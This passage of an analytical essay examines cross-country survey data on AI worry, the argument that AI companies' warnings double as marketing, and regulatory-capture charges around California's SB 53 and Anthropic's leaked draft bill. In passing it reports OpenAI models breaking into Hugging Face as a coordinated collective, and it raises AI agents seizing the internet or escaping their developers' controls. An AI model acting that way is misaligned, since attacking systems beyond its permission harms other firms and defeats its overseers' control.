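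Wealth can't be the whole explanation. In the 2025 Pew survey, South Korea, Israel and Japan were less worried than the typical country, while Brazil was almost as worried as the United States. Kenya and Sweden had the same share of mainly concerned people, 31%, though Sweden is far richer. Within countries, Poushter and colleagues generally found more concern among people with less education, who also tend to be poorer, so being wealthy doesn't seem to make a person afraid of AI. Rich countries may worry because more of their people do office work that AI could take over, but none of these surveys tested that.

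Expectations of economic growth might explain differences in attitudes between countries better than present wealth does. Ipsos found that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks" across countries. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest something similar for India and China, where people may put more weight on growth driven by technology. That is a reasonable guess, but their survey did not test it, and people who feel confident about their country's economy may simply feel confident about most things.

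The countries where Gallup found more worry about AI also have many daily users. But Navigator found that Americans who use AI often are more hopeful about it than those who don't, and Pew found across 25 countries that people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. These findings suggest that using AI doesn't cause the worry. Rich countries probably have more users and more worry for separate reasons.

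### Trust in government

Trust in government is a better-supported explanation. In the 2025 Pew survey, 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and all three countries had below-average concern. Only 22% of Greeks did, and Greece was one of the most worried countries. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% distrusting it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which combines several large international surveys, likewise finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

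The link also appears among individuals. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed 3,235 people in Japan and the United Kingdom in November 2024. In both countries, people who trusted the government, university scientists or other people in general also tended to trust AI more, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and attitudes to technology. But only about a quarter of people in each country trusted the government, so trust in government can't easily explain why Britons are more worried than the Japanese. Fear of AI was more strongly linked to distrust of it in Britain than in Japan. In Japan, people who expected AI to replace their own job trusted it more.

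This evidence doesn't show whether trust in the authorities calms people's fears about AI or liking AI makes them think the authorities can handle it. Some people may also just give favourable answers to every question.

In a large survey in China, people who were generally more open to trusting automated technology saw both more benefits and more risks in AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) used in-person household interviews with 10,294 adults, selected by probability sampling across 31 provinces. Specific beliefs that the technology is competent, well-meaning and principled were each associated with seeing more benefits too, but the belief that it is well-meaning was associated with seeing fewer risks. In some cases, people who saw more risk were also more willing to adopt AI.

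Ding and colleagues call this combination "vigilant trust". They suggest that people may accept a danger they recognize if they think the government has it under control. The survey shows that people in China can be optimistic about AI without thinking it is safe, but it covered only China, so it can't show that they differ from Americans in this respect.

Trust in the rules may matter separately. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers help predict others. Support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough, and also on which parties they supported. Awareness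 of the rules depended mainly on how interested people were in AI and whether they looked for information about it.

The finding on politics differs from Lundgren and Tallberg's, perhaps because voting intentions reflect party loyalty as well as economic views. Cremaschi and colleagues also ruled out some connections in advance, such as an influence of attitudes to AI on voting, so their map can't prove what causes what. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation in their seven countries. Trust may therefore reduce people's fear of AI without reducing their support for regulating it.

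### Media coverage and guarded answers

Differences in news coverage could also explain why some countries worry more, but the evidence is thin. The nearest measure is how much people have heard about AI. In the 2025 Pew survey, this has a correlation of 0.81 with national income (1 would be a perfect match), but a correlation of about 0.36 with concern, calculated from the survey's national figures. Over half of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI and 28% were mainly concerned, while in Brazil 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned. Japanese viewers might have seen reports about helpful robots and American viewers reports about extinction, but none of these surveys recorded what people had heard.

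People in authoritarian countries may also hide their doubts from pollsters, particularly about a technology their government promotes, though this is a guess. Chinese respondents told Ding and colleagues' interviewers about risks, and they agreed more strongly than anyone else in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey that AI requires regulation. But wanting the state to regulate AI is hardly a dissenting opinion in China, so their preference for government over firms could be sincere, cautious or both.

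### Why country averages can mislead

Online surveys in poorer countries reach people who are not typical of the population. When Pew interviewed Indians face to face in 2025, fewer than half had heard even a little about AI, and about a quarter gave no answer on whether they were concerned or excited. An online panel would miss most of these people. Its respondents are likely to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Education and heavy internet use both go with a more favourable view of AI, so the results will overstate the country's optimism. Worry was also low in Pew's Indian sample, at 19%, but only 16% were mainly excited. Many Indians seem not to have formed an opinion yet.

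Lundgren and Tallberg's online sample shows how hard it is to correct for a shortage of less educated respondents. Only about 5% of their Indian respondents, roughly 107 people, had a low level of education, while 58% had a high level. The survey company gave extra weight to the less educated to compensate, so one Indian respondent's answers could count 62 times as much as another's. In Britain, only 3% of respondents had a low level of education. The main results were in the same direction without the weights, but the few less educated people on an online panel may still differ from less educated people in general.

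People also use rating scales differently, and a translated "strongly agree" may be stronger or weaker than the original. Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the experiment higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute mostly to answering habits. It therefore means very little that China ranked first in support for regulation, 0.05 points ahead of Britain. Making people choose between two proposals avoids this problem, and on that measure China had one of the weakest preferences for safety.

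National averages hide most of the disagreement about AI. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) used 2024 data from the International Social Survey Programme to compare how people in 29 countries felt about losing jobs to AI, riding in driverless cars and being operated on by a robot. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers, and the rest was between people in the same country. The Philippines was the most worried country on all three questions, although Stanford HAI describes its region as the most optimistic. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on robotic surgery.

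## The view that warnings are a way to sell AI

Many critics think company leaders who warn about AI are advertising it, because a machine able to end civilisation must also be extremely capable, and AI companies sell capability. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

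Some of these critics think executives exaggerate on purpose. Others, including Serazio, make the milder claim that warnings help sell AI whether or not anybody intends it. He accepts that the risks may be real and writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Richard Seymour similarly says in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon or Hubinger. The milder claim is much harder to refute, because even a sincere warning can make Anthropic's product look powerful.

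### How a warning could sell a product

When a company calls its product dangerous, people infer that it is powerful. That inference makes sense for AI but not for most goods. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report about its worry that F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. He means to show how absurd the AI companies' warnings are, but the example also shows why such a warning would ruin Ford and might help Anthropic. A fire risk only makes a truck worse, while the skills an AI system needs to break into a bank's network are ones the bank would pay for.

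Frightening claims also attract reporters. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology writer Karl Bode calls the coverage of Anthropic's June 2026 statement on pausing AI "a lot of free marketing". Paris Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI systems generate press and also impress potential investors.

Warnings about AI may lead customers to buy it out of fear as well as admiration. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*) that if AI models are dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves, so it stops being an optional purchase. Warnings about jobs could work similarly, since telling employers that AI will replace office workers also tells them that it can do office work. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) called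 fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*.

Warnings may also attract staff and founders, because ambitious people like to work on whatever matters most. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

Last, the company can present itself as the responsible owner of a dangerous thing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* describes the message "We are the responsible ones" as "both a moral claim and a competitive moat", meaning an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Anthropic has used this message with investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic presented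 the sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

### Criti-hype and the sociology of expectations

Seymour calls all this "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in a 2021 essay. Vinsel defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who writes that an app controls its users' minds accepts the seller's claim about how well the app works and disagrees only about whether that is good. The seller then gets an endorsement from an apparent opponent. Vice, introducing a podcast episode about criti-hype, admitted that its own technology reporters were often fond of it.

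Vinsel was complaining mainly about outsiders. In a 2024 follow-up, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he criticised academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology but research whatever new invention is getting the most hype. Seymour extends the word to people inside the companies, whom it fits less well. Hubinger works with the models and did not get his beliefs about AI from press releases. His work gives him better information than an outside critic has, but also a financial interest that most outside critics lack.

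Calling a warning criti-hype also assumes that the technology is weaker than the warning implies. Seymour argues for this assumption separately, saying that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat and so can't form the hidden aims that safety researchers fear. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did damage whether or not they had internal goals. The term "criti-hype" is useful for describing how a false claim spreads, but not for determining whether a claim is false.

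The sociology of expectations offers a broader theory. This branch of research on science and technology, developed by scholars such as Harro van Lente and Nik Brown, studies how claims about the future raise money and support in the present. Its central idea is that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law is a standard example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, and chipmakers came to use the prediction as a timetable. Firms that doubted it still had to keep up because their competitors were planning around it. Van Lente describes this as a promise turning into a requirement.

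A warning about AI contains a forecast of the same kind. Anyone who says superintelligence could kill us all by 2030 is also saying that it could exist by 2030, and an investor can believe that forecast while dismissing the danger. The theory therefore explains how a warning could raise money even from people who don't find it frightening. But it applies just as well to promises that AI will cure cancer, so it gives no reason to think that warnings raise more money than promises do. A forecast that attracts money can also turn out to be right, as Moore's did for decades.

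### "Doom trolling", pitch decks and bomb shelters

In a *New York Times* essay in June 2026, Newport called the AI companies' frightening publicity "doom trolling". The essay followed an Anthropic report on the possibility of AI systems building their own successors. He argued that if the companies believe their products could cause terrible harm, they should stop work at once and do all they can to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he said, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to act like normal companies, which explain what their products are good for and justify the costs.

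This leaves out the reason Marks gave for carrying on despite the danger, which was fear of less responsible rivals. That may be a poor excuse, but it fits neither of Newport's two options. His advice would also require a company that sees a danger to keep quiet about it or shut down, and companies rarely shut down. A reader pointed out in a comment on his post that fossil fuel companies knew of grave risks in the 1970s and worked hard to conceal them.

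*The New Republic* bases its case on timing. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI that the magazine calls "a pitch deck" (slides for investors). Seventeen days later, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes similar timing in June, when both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within two weeks.

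The timing is weak evidence of a profit motive, even though it looks bad. Investors usually take longer than 17 days to agree on a deal of that size, and they look at a company's accounts before they pay. Anthropic also warns about AI so often that any fundraising round will fall soon after a warning. Its sales better explain its valuation. By April its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, triple the figure at the start of the year. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* attributes this growth to its popular coding tools.

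The best-known version of the charge comes from a competitor, Sam Altman, who in April 2026 accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic said was too good at hacking to release. He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the approach was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you had built a bomb and were about to drop it on them, then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026).

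Altman is an awkward person to make this complaint. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He was also trying to win Anthropic's customers when he made the complaint. He may still be right, and after issuing such warnings for years, he may know better than most how they affect an audience. But he was giving his opinion of a rival's tactics, and he offered no inside evidence of why Anthropic did what it did.

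### What GPT-2 shows about exaggeration

Seven years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI had held back a model for safety reasons. It announced GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs by predicting one word after another, but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of chasing publicity. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, which makes the comparison with Mythos tempting.

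OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, so withholding it no longer achieved much. OpenAI released the original that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In hindsight, OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but that does not show that it exaggerated. Exaggerating would mean claiming more than it believed or had grounds for. OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment and admitted it was unsure about the risk, which most headlines left out. It also published the model within nine months, though a company that wanted to preserve a myth about its product could have withheld it for longer. The general worry about machine-written spam and fake news proved sound, but for later, better models.

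It is unclear whether the warning about GPT-2 helped OpenAI commercially. OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so the warning can't have increased its sales. But it made OpenAI far better known, and in July 2019, between the announcement and the full release, Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft had other reasons to invest, such as gaining a large cloud computing customer, and the order of events can't show how much the publicity mattered.

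### What Mythos Preview shows about exaggeration

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, so the $100 million in Altman's joke was going from Anthropic to its partners. Free credits are also an old way to win customers, and the list of partners was strong publicity.

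Sceptics objected that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims. One, quoted in Gary Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, said it "smells overhyped to me", because it was unclear how much humans had helped the model. The British government's AI Security Institute later tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up over previous frontier models", with the largest gains in simulated attacks that required many steps. But Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the tests could not establish whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems.

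The fullest review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came in June from the research group Epoch AI. It separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. An attacker needs both to find a weakness in software and to exploit it, which means working out how to use the weakness to crash or take control of a program.

Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was right. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Critics who had said the two models were equally good were relying on results from an early version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

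The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase may not be due to Mythos's ability alone. Anthropic had just given out $100 million in credits for this kind of search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

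Anthropic had announced a leap in both skills. It was right about one and may have overstated the other. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on whether it had. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that takes existential risk seriously, and was answering complaints that his own video about Mythos had been alarmist. The GPT-2 episode is a poor guide to Mythos because OpenAI was guessing in 2019 about what strangers might do with a text generator, while other people could measure much of what Anthropic claimed in 2026, and the central part held up.

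A real jump in hacking ability is a good reason to restrict a model, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Restricting access to Mythos made it famous, but it also meant that Anthropic turned away paying customers for two months, until it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public in June.

### Whether warnings bring in money

The best evidence that warnings help the companies comes from people who follow the companies' finances for a living. Singh told Peck that this kind of attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company presents itself to investors before it first sells shares. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, thinks the market may value a company more highly the more dangerous its models seem, according to a Chinese account of a discussion among the site's editors, 凤凰网's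 *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Her colleague Sean O'Kane objected that recent incidents don't look like polished publicity. When a company's models attack another firm, as OpenAI's did, investors may conclude that the company can't control its product.

Other analysts told Peck that investors hardly think about extinction. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said the question doesn't usually come up in meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries far more about an ordinary security failure that costs a company money. Four days later, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that Anthropic was still likely to go public in 2026. That suggests the September warnings did little harm to the company's plans, but it doesn't show that they raised the share price.

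There is also evidence that warnings cost AI companies money. Bankers wanted the companies to tone down the fear before selling shares, according to The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026). If so, the people with the most direct interest in a high share price thought fear would lower it. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors expect the talk of doom to prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, which would leave other shareholders with less.

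Anthropic told investors that its executives' statements and its positions on AI safety had drawn criticism from powerful politicians. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences the company foresaw, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. Anthropic said it would probably keep speaking out anyway. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors who lose money can sue over one that was left out, and this is a reason to read the list cautiously. The same caution applies to the filing's passage about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), because the company could hardly omit a danger that its chief executive talks about on television.

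Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how one decision can both lose and win customers. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or not buy at all. It also pleased safety advocates and Trump's critics, and Axios reports that the resulting surge in use briefly took Claude to the top of the US App Store. The surge shows that a reputation for caution can attract users, but it is not evidence that fear does, because Anthropic had turned down a powerful customer on principle, which is quite different from predicting extinction.

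AI companies' own advertisements are a further reason to doubt that fear sells AI to ordinary people. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In the examples he describes, people use AI to organise a book club, help a child write a fan letter and draft a eulogy. The companies mostly promote convenience to the public, which counts against the idea that fear is their main sales pitch. Warnings could still impress investors and governments, who have different reasons to spend money on AI.

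None of this evidence isolates the effect of a warning. Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose in months when it was warning the public, but also improving its products and winning business customers. An experiment could separate the effect of warnings from these other causes by showing buyers the same description of a model with and without a warning from its maker, then asking what they would pay. If a company is publicly traded, researchers can also check whether its share price rises or falls in the hours after its chief executive warns about AI.

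## The view that warnings serve to shut out competitors through regulation

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes Sacks as calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". On this view, Anthropic spreads fear to get laws passed that will keep competitors out.

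Others had made the charge in 2023, after Altman asked a Senate committee that May for a federal agency to license the most capable models. A few weeks later, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that some chief executives stood to gain from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers regulatory capture the most popular cynical explanation for the warnings, and thinks it plainly false.

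Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated the charge after Amodei published a plan for AI legislation on November 30, 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his objection that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggests that the companies may just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

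### How a safety rule can protect a large company

The idea that firms might welcome regulation comes from the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Each firm gains a lot from a favourable rule and will pay lobbyists to get it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. Stigler thought keeping out new competitors was one of the most valuable things a government could do for an industry. His examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

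Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, added the role of moral campaigners in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that also helped the bootleggers. Andreessen applied the phrase to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers. But under Yandle's theory, the Baptists can be sincere and Sunday closing may be good policy, and someone like Amodei could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

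A hypothetical example illustrates Sacks's point about fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year for testing, paperwork and outside evaluators, whatever the developer's size. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a firm with $50 billion in revenue, but a quarter of revenue for a firm with $20 million, which might close. If the law exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the smaller firm would avoid this cost.

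| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with firms under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |

The exemption turns the smallest firm's cost disadvantage into a slight advantage over the giant. It doesn't help the firm with $500 million, which is probably a more serious rival than any start-up and still pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. A company just below the exemption threshold would also save $5 million by staying there. So an exemption shifts the barrier from the smallest firms to medium-sized ones, for which it is much lower.

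Start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the costs of compliance, according to Lawfare. They could be right if, for example, large customers start asking every supplier for the documents that the law requires only from the biggest. Nobody can tell from the text of a bill whether this will happen.

### Who supported California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good test of the charge because Anthropic endorsed it and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it two weeks before Sacks's post. The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Covered developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. The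 largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of revenue for the $50 billion firm in the example.

Few start-ups could afford to train a model large enough to come under SB 53. Renting enough Nvidia H100 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold, would cost very roughly $140 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour and chips running at 40% of their top speed. Some start-ups have investors who would pay for that, but a typical one adapts someone else's model or trains a far smaller one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also notes that SB 53 puts obligations only on model developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

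As a claim about the whole industry, the charge that frontier AI companies want regulation to keep out start-ups fits badly with what most of them did in California. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as did Ng and Andreessen's firm, and Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI and Meta also lobbied against SB 53, as did technology trade groups. Anthropic, the exception, asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It may still have had a commercial reason for taking a different position from the others.

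Anthropic did have a commercial reason to support SB 53, though it has little to do with start-ups. It already published a plan of the kind the law requires, so complying would cost it almost nothing extra, while OpenAI, Meta and other large rivals would have to do the same. This may have been a competitive benefit. But one would also expect a company to support the law if it thought such plans were necessary and wanted everyone to have one.

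### What Amodei proposes

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues for slowing AI development because AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer, and because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. He proposes that each frontier AI company give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

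The proposed agreement between companies to slow AI development raises Stigler's concern that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He also says that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. A company that is ahead has an obvious interest in all companies agreeing to slow down.

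That comparison holds only if everyone slows down by the same amount. A limit on model capability would stop the leader first, and companies that are behind could keep going until they reached it. Whether pacing protects or erodes Anthropic's lead therefore depends on how the limit works, which the September essay leaves largely unspecified.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the idea into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026) describes what the law would require in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, and the government could block their release or training if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public.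 Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Sacks's objection about fixed costs applies to the assessments and the evaluators. The waiting period is different, because a company with more revenue loses more from a delay. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the wait delays a large company's next model by 60 days, and that the model would have brought in $5 billion a year. The company would lose about $820 million, more than 160 times the $5 million cost of compliance in the earlier example. The loss would be smaller if rivals had to wait too, since customers would have no better model to switch to. Even so, the waiting period would be an expensive way for a large company to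 hinder start-ups, most of which don't train frontier models.

Sacks also complained that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. Amodei's outline is about frontier models, so it should not affect an insurer that trains a small model to sort claims. The complaint would be fair if a law defined "frontier" loosely enough to include the insurer's model.

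Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, than on a system of government approval. Constantin also reports that stricter European liability rules start on December 9. Liability has an advantage here, since a firm that harms nobody pays little. But a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does much less to prevent disasters whose damages would far exceed that amount, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

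### The leaked bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, had already proposed that the rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The small firm in the cost example would be exempt because it falls below both the revenue and the research spending thresholds.

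In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page text that never mentions Anthropic, though a company spokesperson confirmed the draft was Anthropic's. The draft has the same 10²⁵ compute line and $500 million revenue test, but it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute line, whatever their revenue. It has two tiers of developer, so the revenue test no longer seems to decide whether the law applies, only how much a developer must do.

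This gives Sacks a better argument than he had against SB 53. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". By the same rough arithmetic as before, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million in rented chips. Many start-ups can afford that, and the price falls as chips improve. The draft also counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total, so a small firm that customises a large downloadable model might come under the law if a court decided that customising it amounts to training it.

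Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out" over its safety concerns. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thinks it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

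The bill's details support much of this criticism. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. States would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

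Sacks and Hashim both accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, but Sacks thinks the company wants rules heavy enough to crush small competitors, while Hashim thinks it wants rules light enough for it to tolerate. The draft could do some of both, since a wide definition can be combined with weak powers, but its provisions on blocking models and overriding the states fit Hashim's account better. A firm using fear to win a monopoly would not obviously want to make it so hard for the government to stop a model.

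Capture therefore also worries people who want strong regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) argues that Trump is foolish to think no regulation is needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. This position is coherent and probably popular, since most Americans want regulation but distrust AI company leaders.

### Why the compute line is hard to draw

The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations mattered more than people outside the companies knew. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

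Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall below California's threshold, assuming that his figures count every stage of training that the law counts. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a report when releasing a model, apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic had endorsed a law that applied to fewer of its products than the public believed.

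This makes Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 look like less of a sacrifice, but it also makes the company's later proposal look less selfish. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover any Anthropic models between that figure and SB 53's threshold. Critics can't easily argue both that SB 53 doesn't cover Anthropic's best models and that the lower threshold is a ploy to regulate its competitors.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a developer can build a more powerful model with the same number of operations. Cheaper chips also let ordinary companies afford more operations. A threshold that once covered only the few most dangerous models will gradually miss some dangerous ones and cover some harmless ones. Sacks is right that models built with 10²⁵ operations may soon no longer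 be at the frontier, but raising the threshold would exempt more powerful models.

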